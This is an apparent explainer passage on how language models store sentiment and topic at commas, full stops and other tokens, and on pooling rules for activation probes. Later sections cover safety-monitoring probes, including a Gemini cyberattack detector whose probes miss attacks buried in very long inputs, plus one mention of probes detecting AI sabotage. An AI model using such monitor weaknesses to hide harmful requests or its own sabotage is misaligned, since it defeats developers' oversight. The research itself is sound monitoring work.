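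How much a model loses by ignoring sentiment depends on the position. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all reviews are favourable. After the full stop, the next token is "I" in 22% of favourable reviews and 18% of unfavourable ones. A model that ignores sentiment would predict 20% for both, which raises its expected loss by about 0.001 nats. After "Overall, the film is", suppose the next token is "great" in 60% of favourable reviews and 10% of unfavourable ones. Predicting 35% for both raises the expected loss by about 0.15 nats, more than 100 times as much. Predictive sufficiency is therefore a good reason to expect sentiment in the final-layer vector at "is", but almost no reason to expect it at the full stop. It applies only to the final-layer vector that produces the prediction, so it doesn't show where the information was in earlier layers.

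### Topic and sentiment

Topic should be useful at far more positions, because it affects the probability of nearly every content word. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Deep de Finetti*, write the next-word distribution as an average over possible topic mixtures $\theta$:

$$P(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_n) = \int P(t_{n+1} \mid \theta)\, P(\theta \mid t_1, \dots, t_n)\, d\theta$$

This holds exactly only if word order doesn't matter. Word order does matter in language, but ignoring it is a fair approximation when identifying a document's topic. A standard topic model was used to label each document with a mixture of 20 topics, and linear probes were then trained to recover that mixture from language models. The table shows how often the probes identified the main topic.

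| Model | Newsgroup posts | Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 61.4% | 86.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 62.6% | 87.3% |
| GPT-2 with random weights | 27.3% | 58.1% |

Training clearly helps, although the score of 58.1% shows how much of a topic is evident from the words alone. For each dataset, the researchers used either the last token or the average of all tokens, whichever worked better, so these figures don't favour one position. They also trained probes at 100 relative positions in the newsgroup posts. The probes did better where the language model predicted the text better, even after adjusting for position and document difficulty. One would expect this if topic and next-word prediction depend on the same information.

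Rofin and colleagues didn't measure topic or sentiment, so applying their decomposition to either is an inference. Topic helps predict the next token so often that direct learning alone could put a copy of it at most positions. Some of the Gemma features fit this. A feature for poverty and marginalised communities had a $Q$ of 0.66, and one for legal and political events had 0.56, so removing either changed the next prediction more than all the later ones measured. But Rofin and colleagues sampled only features with $Q$ between 0.1 and 1.1, so these may not be typical of topic features.

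Sentiment has fewer direct uses than topic. In the film review, it helps most at the words just before "superb", "dull" and "happy". At the commas, it does little to predict whether the next word is "the" or "but", except that a change of tone makes "but" more likely. If a model stores the review's sentiment at the first comma, the main causes are probably pre-caching for later judgements and weights learned at positions where sentiment mattered. If so, myopic training should weaken sentiment information at the commas more than topic information.

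## Sentiment stored at commas, full stops and names

Next-token training gives a model some reason to record sentiment at the first comma of the film review, but not a strong one. Later studies of punctuation usually start from a 2023 experiment by Tigges and colleagues. In GPT-2-small and two Pythia models, they found that later predictions depend on the sentiment stored at commas, full stops and certain nouns. They call this storage the "summarization motif". They came across it while studying the more basic question of how a model represents sentiment.

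### Finding a sentiment direction

Tigges and colleagues began with short reviews built from a template:

> I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is

The adjective and verb are either both favourable or both unfavourable, so the natural next word is something like "great" or "terrible". For each prompt $x$, they took the hidden state $a_x$ at the adjective and looked for a direction that separates the favourable prompts $P$ from the unfavourable ones $N$. The simplest of their five methods subtracts one average from the other:

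$$d = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{x \in P} a_x \; - \; \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{x \in N} a_x$$

The dot product $h \cdot d$ then gives a sentiment reading for the hidden state $h$ at any position, including a comma. Two of the other methods, K-means clustering and principal component analysis, use no labels. Logistic regression trains a linear probe. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for the direction that most changes the model's answer when the researcher swaps the values along it. In the first layer of GPT-2-small, the five directions were similar. Every pair had a cosine similarity of at least 0.73, while a random direction had a similarity of at most 0.02 with any of them.

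A direction can separate words without affecting the model's predictions, so Tigges and colleagues tested for an effect with activation patching. They ran the model on one prompt, saved its hidden states, and inserted them into a run on a prompt with the opposite sentiment. A directional version replaces only the hidden states' component along $d$. The table shows how often this reversed the preference of Pythia-1.4b, using the best layer for each method. The second column uses phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews with human labels.

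| Method | Template reviews | Treebank phrases |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Mean difference | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| Random direction | 0.0% | 0.6% |

DAS has an advantage here because it optimises the same kind of effect that the test measures, and Tigges and colleagues warn that it can overfit. But they fitted it only to the template, and it still reversed over half of the answers on real phrases, while the logistic regression direction reversed only a sixth. A good probe direction can evidently miss much of what the model relies on.

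### A summary at the word "movie"

The obvious way to complete the template is for the final position, "is", to attend directly to "incredible" and "enjoyed". GPT-2-small does this, but some of the sentiment takes a detour. Tigges and colleagues traced it with path patching, which alters only the signal that passes from one part of the network to another. They identified nine attention heads that do most of the work. The most important ones, numbered by layer and head, divide it up as follows:

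1. At the second "movie", heads 7.1 and 7.5 attend mainly to the adjective and the verb, and add sentiment information to that position.
2. At "is", head 8.5 attends mainly to the second "movie". Head 9.2 attends to it too, along with the adjective and the verb.
3. Also at "is", heads 10.1 and 10.4 attend mostly to the adjective and the verb directly.

When a review uses the word "movie" both before its verdict and at the end, the causal mask prevents the first "movie" from carrying any information from the verdict. The second can carry that information because it comes after the whole review, and it also names the thing being reviewed.

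The indirect route through "movie" has a small effect. Patching the signal from head 7.1 through the two heads that draw on "movie" shifted the logit difference (the gap between the model's scores for the favourable and unfavourable continuations) by 7%. For head 7.5, the shift was 4%. In a prompt this short, the final position can easily get sentiment information directly from the words that express it.

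### Two people and two commas

A model can solve the movie template by detecting whether the words are pleasant. Tigges and colleagues therefore wrote a harder task, in which each story introduces one person who hates parties and another who loves them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the text breaks off after "Jack feels very". The model has to rank "excited" above "nervous" if Jack loves parties, and below it if he hates them. Pythia-2.8b was the smallest model that could do this.

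In this model, information about Jack moved in two steps. Heads at the repeated name "Jack" and at "feels" attended mostly to the comma after "Jack loves parties", and less to the phrase itself. Heads at the final "very" then attended to the repeated name and to "feels". Path patching confirmed that the heads depended partly on the comma and that information at the name and at "feels" affected the answer.

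The heads attended to the comma belonging to the person in question, which suggests that each comma summarises its own clause. A running total of sentiment would be little use in these stories, because one person's love of parties would cancel out the other's dislike. If so, the second comma in the film review would hold only the verdict on the script, although Tigges and colleagues did not test a review with mixed clauses this way.

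To compare the commas with the words before them, the researchers prepared a second version of each story with the preferences reversed. They copied parts of the model's run on the reversed story into its run on the original, keeping the attention weights frozen at their original levels. The patch therefore changed the values that each head averages but not the weights. Without freezing, the weights would also change, because altered hidden states produce altered queries and keys. A head that normally attends to the comma might then attend to "loves" instead, and the comma would look unimportant even though the model usually relies on it.

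| Values replaced | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The full phrases, including the commas | −75% |
| The words alone | −38% |
| The commas alone | −37% |

Because a comma is the same token in both versions of the story, its effect can only come from information carried over from the words before it. That effect was as large as the effect of all those words together. The separate effects of the words and the commas add up to the full effect, as expected if later heads use them as separate sources. Some heads responded mainly when the words changed and others mainly when the commas changed, which also suggests partly separate mechanisms.

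These figures describe what the model uses in a normal run. They don't show how well it could perform without the commas, because freezing also prevents it from compensating for their loss.

### The effect of distance

Tigges and colleagues then tested whether summaries matter more when the answer comes later. They ended each preference phrase with a full stop and followed it with irrelevant text about a hat, a bicycle or a walk round a lake. For each length of irrelevant text, they divided the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the phrases before them.

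| Irrelevant tokens after each phrase | Full-stop effect ÷ phrase effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With 22 irrelevant filler tokens, the full stops mattered 15% more than the phrases. Nearness to the answer probably doesn't explain this, because a full stop is only one token nearer than the word before it, with or without the filler. Tigges and colleagues suggest that summaries may become more important as models handle longer texts.

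This conclusion rests on only four ratios from one model and one kind of story. A ratio can also rise because the words lose influence, even if the full stops gain none. The starting value of 0.29 is far below the 0.97 (37 divided by 38) that the commas reached in the previous experiment. The original stories had a few more words after each comma, such as "and joins them whenever possible", and those words repeat the preference. The relative influence of words and punctuation seems to depend a good deal on the wording.

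### How much commas matter in real film reviews

In the most important experiment, which uses natural text, Tigges and colleagues added "Review Sentiment:" to the end of treebank reviews and checked whether Pythia-2.8b gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability. They kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They then used ablation, which removes information from the model's hidden states to test how the model performs without it. Directional ablation removes the component along the DAS sentiment direction. Mean ablation replaces a comma's entire vector with the average comma vector from the dataset.

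| Ablation | Fall in logit difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Random directions, all tokens | under 1% | over 99% |
| Sentiment direction, all tokens | 71% | 62% |
| Sentiment direction, commas only | 18% | 82% |
| Whole vector, commas only | 17% | 81% |

Guessing between two labels gives 50%, so the intact model is 50 points above chance. Removing the sentiment direction everywhere costs 38 of those points and removing it at the commas costs 18:

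$$\frac{100 - 62}{100 - 50} = 76\% \qquad\qquad \frac{100 - 82}{100 - 50} = 36\% \qquad\qquad \frac{18}{38} \approx 47\%$$

The first two figures are shares of the above-chance accuracy. The third is the basis for saying that commas account for nearly half of the sentiment direction's effect. This is striking because the researchers did nothing to ensure that the commas ended opinionated phrases.

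Commas account for only about a quarter of the effect when it is measured by logit difference, which fell by 71% when the direction was missing everywhere and by 18% when it was missing at commas. Their share can be larger when measured by accuracy, because accuracy changes only when the model's preference switches sides. A modest loss can switch many borderline reviews, and a much larger loss then adds fewer new errors, so "between a quarter and a half" is a fairer estimate of the commas' share than "nearly half".

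In the last row of the table, replacing the whole vector at the commas reduced accuracy about as much as removing only the sentiment direction, so nearly everything the commas contributed to this task lay along that direction. Without any information specific to each review's commas, the model still classified 81% of the reviews correctly, so in most cases it must have had enough evidence at other positions. Its actual reliance on commas could be greater than 18 points. Tigges and colleagues don't mention freezing attention here, so the attention heads may have compensated by attending to the words that reveal sentiment.

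The 62% is also hard to interpret because the model may represent some sentiment along other directions. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) raises this possibility, noting that the direction found for a concept can vary with the data and with how the probe is trained. Tigges and colleagues also wondered whether they had found the sentiment direction or only the main component of several. When they tried DAS with two and three dimensions in Pythia-1.4b, it reversed 49.0% and 39.4% of answers on treebank phrases, compared with 53.5% for one dimension. The template reviews may be too simple to reveal any other directions.

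Other neutral tokens may carry sentiment too. Tigges and colleagues looked at when some neurons in GPT-2-small that add strongly to the sentiment direction are active. One responds to "but" after "not bad", and another seems to respond to "however" and "on the other hand" after something negative. In the film review, "but" follows a complaint about the script, so the model could plausibly represent there that the verdict is about to improve.

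### Punctuation in GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma

The Pythia results might not hold for other models. *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) tested full stops and question marks in GPT-2-small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The task was logical reasoning. A typical prompt is "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", and the answer is true, false or unknown. The models performed close to chance, so the researchers fine-tuned them before the tests, which raised accuracy to 93–96%.

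They then set hidden states to zero after one layer at a time. Punctuation counts as necessary in a layer if zeroing only the punctuation makes accuracy collapse, and as sufficient if accuracy stays high after zeroing everything else. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's, although it was sufficient in three of Gemma's layers.

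The GPT-2 result mostly concerns the question mark, which alone was both necessary and sufficient in each of the last five layers. The question mark also comes at the end of the question, where the model produces its answer, so zeroing it in the late layers should ruin the answer no matter where the model kept the evidence earlier. The result therefore supports the view that the last token holds what a probe needs at least as well as it supports summary positions. Full stops were necessary but not sufficient in the first five layers.

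Swapping full stops between prompts is a better test of summaries in the middle of a text. The preprint *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) describes replacing the hidden state at the full stop after "Dave is nice" with the one after "Ben is purple", then asking whether Ben is purple. If the model answers as though it had read the sentence about Ben, the full stop must have carried that information. In DeepSeek, the rate of such answers was about 20% for swaps in most layers but about 60% at layer 4. The rate in GPT-2 also peaked at layer 4. In both models, swapping the words of the first sentence lost most of its effect at about the same depth, so the researchers suggest that information moves from the words to the full stop in the early layers. In Gemma, swapping the full stop had almost no effect.

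Chauhan and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference. One is that Gemma learned partly by imitating a larger model, and the other is the length of text each model can handle. They say this length is shortest for GPT-2 and longest for Gemma, but their own comparison lists 1,000 tokens for GPT-2, 8,000 for Gemma and 16,000 for DeepSeek, which makes DeepSeek's the longest. The second explanation would also conflict with Tigges and colleagues' expectation that longer contexts make summaries more important.

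Fine-tuning could also explain why some models rely more on punctuation than others. The researchers retrained all of GPT-2's weights but made only small, restricted updates to DeepSeek and Gemma, and GPT-2 relied most on punctuation. Their dataset, RuleTaker, consists of short facts and rules that each end in a full stop, so training on it could teach a model to store a fact there. An earlier workshop abstract by Chauhan and Geiger, *GPT-2 Small Fine-Tuned on Logical Reasoning Summarizes Information on Punctuation Tokens*, has the same limitation because it also studied a fine-tuned model. The models that Tigges and colleagues studied had no such training.

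Zeroing is also a crude intervention. A vector of zeros is unlike anything the later layers normally receive, and Chauhan and colleagues note that other parts of a network can compensate for a missing component. The outcome also depends on how many other tokens are left intact. When they zeroed the full stops at layer 4 of GPT-2 and kept the question mark, accuracy was high with one in 15 of the other tokens intact, but it fell as they kept more. They suggest that the other tokens "dilute" the question mark. If so, the sufficiency test partly measures how easily a position stands out among zeros.

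Even odder, punctuation was sufficient but not necessary at DeepSeek's last layer. The answer depends on a single vector after that layer, so punctuation should be both necessary and sufficient if the vector belongs to a punctuation mark, and neither if it doesn't. The layer-by-layer counts are therefore best treated as rough evidence that models differ.

### Rebuilding a text from one token

A different approach measures how much of the preceding text a token's hidden states contain. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, took the hidden states at one position from every layer, combined them into a single vector $e_i$, and trained a copy of the language model to rebuild the preceding text from it. Their score is

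$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \dots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

where $w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}$ are the preceding tokens. A lower score means a better reconstruction. On passages from Wikipedia, determiners such as "the" and punctuation marks had the lowest average scores, and nouns had among the highest. The ranking held for models of several sizes from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, none of them fine-tuned on a task that favours punctuation.

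This broadens the earlier findings in one respect, because "the" does not end a clause. A token with little content of its own to represent may have more room for context. If so, summaries would tend to appear at any such token, including "the" and "was" in the film review as well as the commas. The score covers all kinds of content, though, so a vector could support a good reconstruction of a review's wording while containing little information about its overall verdict, or it could record the verdict while losing most of the words.

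Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted such tokens from two benchmarks. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong tests reasoning about facts scattered through a long text, here up to 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy for two of the four models they tested. Stopwords are common function words such as "the" and "and".

| Tokens deleted | MMLU: Llama-3-8B | MMLU: Mistral-7B | BABILong: Llama-3-8B | BABILong: Mistral-7B |
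|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 42.3% | 38.8% | 37.3% |
| Punctuation | 41.9% | 41.1% | 35.9% | 32.2% |
| Articles | 41.5% | 41.3% | 38.9% | 36.8% |
| Stopwords | 36.5% | 35.9% | 33.1% | 32.4% |
| Stopwords and punctuation | 35.1% | 35.0% | 30.7% | 31.4% |
| Only those GPT-4o judged safe to delete | 40.3% | 39.2% | 36.0% | 31.2% |

Deleting punctuation lowered scores by about one point on MMLU and three to five points on BABILong. The larger drop on long texts is consistent with punctuation storing information for later use. But deletion also removes the punctuation's own contribution to the meaning and makes the text look unusual, and either change could lower scores. People also find "The acting was superb the script was dull" harder to read than a punctuated version, and that isn't evidence that they store information in the punctuation.

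Razzhigaev and colleagues tried to control for meaning by having GPT-4o delete only tokens it could remove without changing the meaning, but scores still fell. On BABILong, however, Mistral and the smallest model tested, Qwen2.5-1.5B, did slightly worse after this selective deletion than after losing all stopwords and punctuation. If scores fell because the models lost places to store information, deleting fewer of those places shouldn't hurt more. Either the differences are noise or GPT-4o's edits disrupted the texts in some other way.

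Ablation avoids this confusion because it leaves the comma in the text and changes only the activations at its position. The *SepLLM* experiment on Llama-3 also left the text intact and restricted which tokens later positions could attend to. Both methods give better evidence about where the model stores information than any result from deleting tokens.

### Newer models

The largest model in the 2023 study had 2.8 billion parameters, and none of the later work described here closely repeats that study's film-review ablation. The most similar experiment on newer models is in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, by McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026). They examined the full stop in seven models, including Gemma-3-27b, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-14b. For each model, they took the full stop's hidden state at five depths and trained a small transformer to write out the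 preceding sentence from that vector alone. They counted an answer as correct only if every word was right.

For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoders were perfect at every depth in every model. Accuracy was typically above 85% for lists of three to five nouns and above 50% for complex sentences. Chauhan and colleagues found little sign of summaries in a much older and smaller relative of Gemma-3-27b, but Gemma-3-27b's full stop contains detailed information about the sentence, at least in a form that a purpose-built decoder can recover.

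McCoy and colleagues also studied the format of that information. They approximated the full stop's vector with

$$W \left( \sum_i f_i \otimes r_i \right) + b$$

where $f_i$ is a vector for a word, $r_i$ is a vector for its role in the sentence, $\otimes$ combines the two into a matrix, and $W$ and $b$ map the sum to a vector of the right size. The approximation worked best when a word's role was its place counted from both ends of the sentence. Roles based on grammar did worse. So the full stop seems to hold something closer to an ordered list of words than to an analysis of the sentence. For the film review, such a list would include "superb", "dull" and "happy", but a probe might still have to work out the verdict from them.

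Each simple sentence consists of a noun, a verb and a second noun, chosen from 80, 16 and 80 options, so one vector needs to hold only about 17 bits to identify it. The decoders also succeeded at the first layer, where the full stop has had only one round of attention to the other tokens. The model has had little chance to compute a summary by then, so the decoders were probably using a mixture of the words' own vectors. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that this experiment doesn't show whether the language models themselves use what the decoders recover. The experiment also tested only the full stop, so the vector at "poet" might have allowed an equally good reconstruction.

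## Ways to read one property from many positions

Suppose a model records the sentiment of a film review at its commas, its full stop and words such as "superb". Several vectors in one layer are then useful to a probe, but the review should get a single label, so a pooling rule has to combine the information from different positions. Each pooling rule suits some patterns of storage and can miss the property when it is stored differently.

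### Seven rules

Let $h_i$ be the hidden state at position $i$ of a text with $n$ tokens, and let $s_i = w \cdot h_i$ be a linear probe's score for that position. Each rule gives the whole text a score $S$. The probe classifies the text as having the property if $S + b$ is positive, where $b$ is a constant.

| Rule | Score of the text, $S$ | Pattern of storage it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | $s_n$ | The complete feature is at the end |
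| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_i$ | Copies at most positions, or evidence that adds up |
| Max | $\max_i s_i$ | Clear evidence at one position, wherever it is |
| Max of rolling means | $\max_i \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=0}^{m-1} s_{i+t}$ | Evidence in one passage of about $m$ tokens |
| Softmax | $\sum_i a_i s_i$ with $a_i \propto \exp(s_i/\phi)$ | Strong evidence at a few positions |
| Attention | $\sum_i a_i\,(v \cdot h_i)$ with $a_i \propto \exp(q \cdot h_i)$ | Evidence at positions of a recognisable kind |
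| Covariance | $\left\langle W,\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (L^{\top} h_i)(R^{\top} h_i)^{\top} \right\rangle$ | Features that occur together at the same positions |

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compares the first six rules. In the softmax and attention rules, the weights $a_i$ add up to one. Lowering the temperature $\phi$ gives high scores more weight in the softmax rule, which behaves like the max when $\phi$ is very low and like the mean when $\phi$ is very high.

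The max and softmax rules favour high scores and nearly ignore low ones. In the toy version of the film review, "superb" scored +2, "dull" −3 and "happy" +2. The other 12 tokens scored 0, so the mean is about 0.07. If the reviewer had left "bored" (−2) instead of "happy", the mean would fall to −0.2, but the max would still be 2. Max therefore suits a property that gives at least one token a high score when it is present, such as a dangerous request, but not a verdict that depends on the balance of praise and complaint.

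An attention probe separates where to look from what to read. The query $q$ decides how much weight a position gets, and the value vector $v$ decides what that position contributes. A probe could learn a $q$ that picks out commas whatever their sentiment, and a $v$ that reads sentiment there. With several heads, it adds up the results of several such pairs:

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{H} \sum_{i} a_i^{(k)} \,(v_k \cdot h_i), \qquad a_i^{(k)} = \frac{\exp(q_k \cdot h_i)}{\sum_p \exp(q_k \cdot h_p)}$$

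One head might then read the commas and another the adjectives.

Covariance pooling uses the products of pairs of features. The learned matrices $L$ and $R$ reduce each hidden state to a few numbers. The probe multiplies these numbers together at each position, averages the products over the text and weights the results with $W$. If the two tokens of one text have the feature values (1, 1) and (0, 0), and those of another have (1, 0) and (0, 1), both texts have the mean (0.5, 0.5), so a probe on the mean can't tell them apart. But the average product of the two features is 0.5 in the first text and 0 in the second. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) explains that, in general, the mean keeps only first-order statistics of the token vectors and loses how they vary together. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which uses probes to detect sabotage by AI models, subtracts the average from each position before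 multiplying, so its version needs at least two tokens.

Covariance pooling ignores the order of the hidden states, as do the mean, max, softmax and attention rules. Shuffling the 15 vectors of the film review wouldn't change their outputs, so any information about word order must already be in the vectors.

### Pooling states or pooling scores

A probe can pool the hidden states and classify the result, or score every position and pool the scores. With a linear classifier and the mean, the order makes no difference:

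$$w \cdot \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_i h_i \right) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i w \cdot h_i$$

The same holds for attention, because its weights also add up to one, but not for the max. Suppose two tokens have the hidden states (3, −3) and (−3, 3), and $w = (1, 1)$. Both tokens score 0, so the highest score is 0. Taking the largest value of each entry instead gives (3, 3), a vector neither token has, which scores 6.

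In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, Fujikawa and Sato (2026) compared max and mean pooling for detecting factual errors in models' answers. They tested three models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets, for a total of 12 settings. Taking the max of each entry of the raw hidden states across token positions did worse than taking the mean in nine settings. When the probe first converted each hidden state into 256 learned features, the max beat the mean in all 12. Adding this step changed the mean's score by at most 0.2 points.

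A single entry of a hidden state rarely means anything alone, so its maximum over a text is mostly noise. A learned feature, however, can represent something specific, such as a doubtful name. Comparisons of "max pooling" may disagree partly because they take the maximum of different quantities. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* takes the maximum of activation entries and found this method best on two of three tasks, whereas McKenzie and colleagues take the maximum of scores.

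### The same evidence under different rules

A small example shows how far the rules can disagree. Texts A and B each have 100 tokens. In A, one token scores 6 and the rest score 0. In B, ten adjacent tokens score 1 and the rest score 0.

| Rule | Text A | Text B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.06 | 0.10 | B |
| Max | 6 | 1 | A |
| Max of five-token rolling means | 1.2 | 1 | A |
| Softmax, temperature 1 | 4.82 | 0.23 | A |
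| Last token, evidence earlier in the text | 0 | 0 | neither |

The softmax figure for A comes from giving the telling token a weight of $e^6/(e^6 + 99)$, or about 0.80. In B, the ten tokens that each score 1 have a combined weight of $10e/(10e + 90)$, or about 0.23.

The last token scores 0 in both texts unless the evidence falls there. In a real model, attention could carry the evidence forward to the last position, but the scores at the other positions don't determine the resulting score there.

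The ranking also depends on a rule's settings. With a window of more than six tokens, the rolling mean ranks B higher, because A's single high score is averaged over more tokens. The softmax rule switches to B at a temperature just under 10.

The correct ranking depends on what produced A's high score. A should rank higher if the score comes from an explicit request for a weapon in a long, otherwise harmless document, but B should rank higher if it comes from the word "emergency" in "emergency exit".

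Longer texts make these differences much larger. If text A grows to a million tokens and all the new ones score 0, its max is still 6 and its best five-token mean is still 1.2, but its mean falls to 0.000006 and its softmax score to about 0.002. The softmax still gives the token that scores 6 far more weight than any other token, but the combined weight of the others is much larger.

The max has the opposite problem, because a longer text has more chances to cause a false alarm. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless text of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of causing one.

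### One label for the whole text

The example assumes the token scores already exist, but a probe has to learn them. A label such as "favourable" applies to the whole review rather than to individual tokens. The simplest approach is to copy the label to every position and treat the film review as 15 training examples.

The causal mask makes these copied labels contradictory. The versions of the film review that end in "happy" and "bored" share their first 13 hidden states, so each of those vectors gets both labels and the probe can only guess there. In a long text, such positions can far outnumber those where the text so far determines the label, and they then have the most influence on $w$.

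The result is a forecast, which can be useful for a safety monitor that has to raise an alarm while a model is still writing. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel et al., 2026) defines its target as the probability that the whole exchange is harmful, given the tokens so far. But a high score early in a text may mean only that such beginnings usually lead to harm, so it doesn't show that the model has already recorded the property.

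The alternative is to pool during training, so that only the text's overall score has to match the label. Machine learning researchers call this multiple-instance learning: each text is a "bag" of tokens, and only the bag has a label. The pooling rule then determines which tokens the probe learns from. The correction to each token's score is proportional to

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial s_i} = \frac{1}{n} \ \text{(mean)}, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial s_i} = a_i \left( 1 + \frac{s_i - S}{\phi} \right) \ \text{(softmax)}$$

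For the max, the factor is 1 at the highest-scoring token and 0 at every other token. In text A, the mean gives the telling token a factor of 0.01, the same as each of the 99 others. Softmax at temperature 1 gives the telling token a factor of about 1.75, because raising its score also raises its weight.

Fujikawa and Sato prove a version of this for their network. If at most $r$ of a text's $n$ tokens carry any learned feature, the squared size of the gradient is larger under the max than under the mean, by a factor that grows at least as fast as $(n/r)^2$. The proof assumes that the other tokens contribute nothing, and it covers only texts that have the property.

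However, a strong signal can train the probe on the wrong feature, because the max reinforces whichever token currently scores highest. If harmful texts often mention a certain virus, the probe may learn to detect only the virus's name.

Training with one rule and reading with another can also hurt performance. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions at the last token, then took the maximum of their scores over all tokens. This reduced AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, by up to 0.10 for truthfulness. The paper notes that this loss applies only to directions fitted at the last token. A direction trained on all positions might do better.

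### High-stakes conversations

Much of the recent evidence comes from safety monitoring, where developers want warnings about conversations while using little compute. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise "high-stakes" interactions, in which a model's output could lead to serious harm. The probes took hidden states from layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B as input. GPT-4o wrote the training texts, and the test data included real conversations, medical notes and requests to use software tools.

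Attention, softmax and mean probes did best, with small differences between them. Attention had the highest average AUROC on the development data, above 0.95, but softmax did slightly better on the test data. Last-token probes consistently did poorly. The max and rolling-mean probes did nearly as well as the best probes on one set of medical dialogues, perhaps because particular words determine the label there.

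McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the leading rules work well because they use every token. But the last token can attend to the whole conversation, so this explanation also assumes that the model doesn't gather the property there in a readable form. The change of data may also have hurt the last-token probe more than the others, because medical notes end differently from invented user messages and a probe that reads one position can't average out that difference across tokens.

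In their attention probe, the tokens that $q$ weights most can differ from those that $v$ scores highest. In one example, the value vector gave "jammer" a high score, but the query gave most of the weight to "research" and "purposes", and the probe classified the request as low-stakes. In another, the word "emergency" in a question about emergency exit doors was enough to cause a false alarm.

The choice of which tokens to pool can matter as much as the pooling formula. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on the same high-stakes data. They found that 53% of the tokens in a training example were chat-template markers, which are the same in every conversation. They excluded these markers because they diluted the signal. A fixed set of markers makes up more of a short message than of a long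 one, so a plain mean that includes them partly measures length. If their share were constant, they would shrink every mean equally and leave the ranking unchanged. Across high-stakes conversations, deception and sycophancy, the best pooling rule depended on the behaviour and the data.

### What very long inputs did to the Gemini probes

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. To test them on long inputs, the researchers surrounded requests with entire code repositories. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and most of the probes had been trained only on shorter inputs. Google DeepMind has used the findings in deployed versions of Gemini.

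One new design, the rolling attention probe, takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then the highest result over all windows:

$$S = \max_t \ \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j \,(v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

Here $y_j$ is the hidden state at position $j$ after a small neural network transforms it. Dividing by the attention within the window removes the rest of the text from the calculation, so extra code elsewhere can't dilute a malicious passage. The probe has ten heads by default. A second design, MultiMax, drops the windows and adds up each head's highest value across all tokens.

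| Probe | Missed attacks, short inputs | Missed attacks, long inputs | False alarms, long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear, max of a moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
| Attention in training, MultiMax in use | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
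| MultiMax throughout | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Rolling attention | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |

The two linear rows show dilution most clearly. Both probes were trained with the mean. In use, one averages the scores over the whole input, while the other takes the highest value of a running average that halves the weight of earlier tokens at each new token. Using the running average instead of the mean cut missed attacks on long inputs from 99% to under 2%. The evidence was still readable near the malicious passage, but averaging over the whole input had diluted it. The running average also raised false alarms on long inputs from 0.5% to 13.55%, and it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

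Attention probes also missed most long attacks, as the million-token version of text A would suggest. Training them on long inputs fixed this, so they can learn to handle length, but it made training 22 times as expensive. Rolling attention did almost as well without any long training data. Reading an attention probe with MultiMax caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of harmless long inputs, so an unrestricted maximum didn't solve the problem either.

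The researchers chose each probe's alarm threshold on short inputs, with a heavy penalty for false alarms on ordinary traffic. The percentages depend on this threshold as well as on how well each probe ranks texts. No design was best everywhere. The rolling probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, and the attention probe trained on long inputs missed 29%.

### Requiring evidence from a longer passage

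False alarms are a particular problem in biology and chemistry, where legitimate experts use the same terms as attackers. He and colleagues argue that softmax and max rules make this worse by letting a few sensitive words decide the result. Their probe first averages the scores of the latest 16 tokens at each position, giving $\bar{s}_t$. In training, it then averages the $K$ highest of these window scores, with $K = 8$:

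$$S = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{top } K} \bar{s}_t$$

For harmless exchanges, the training loss adds a penalty on uneven scores:

$$\text{penalty} = \frac{\sum_t p_t \,(\bar{s}_t - \mu)^2}{\sum_t p_t}$$

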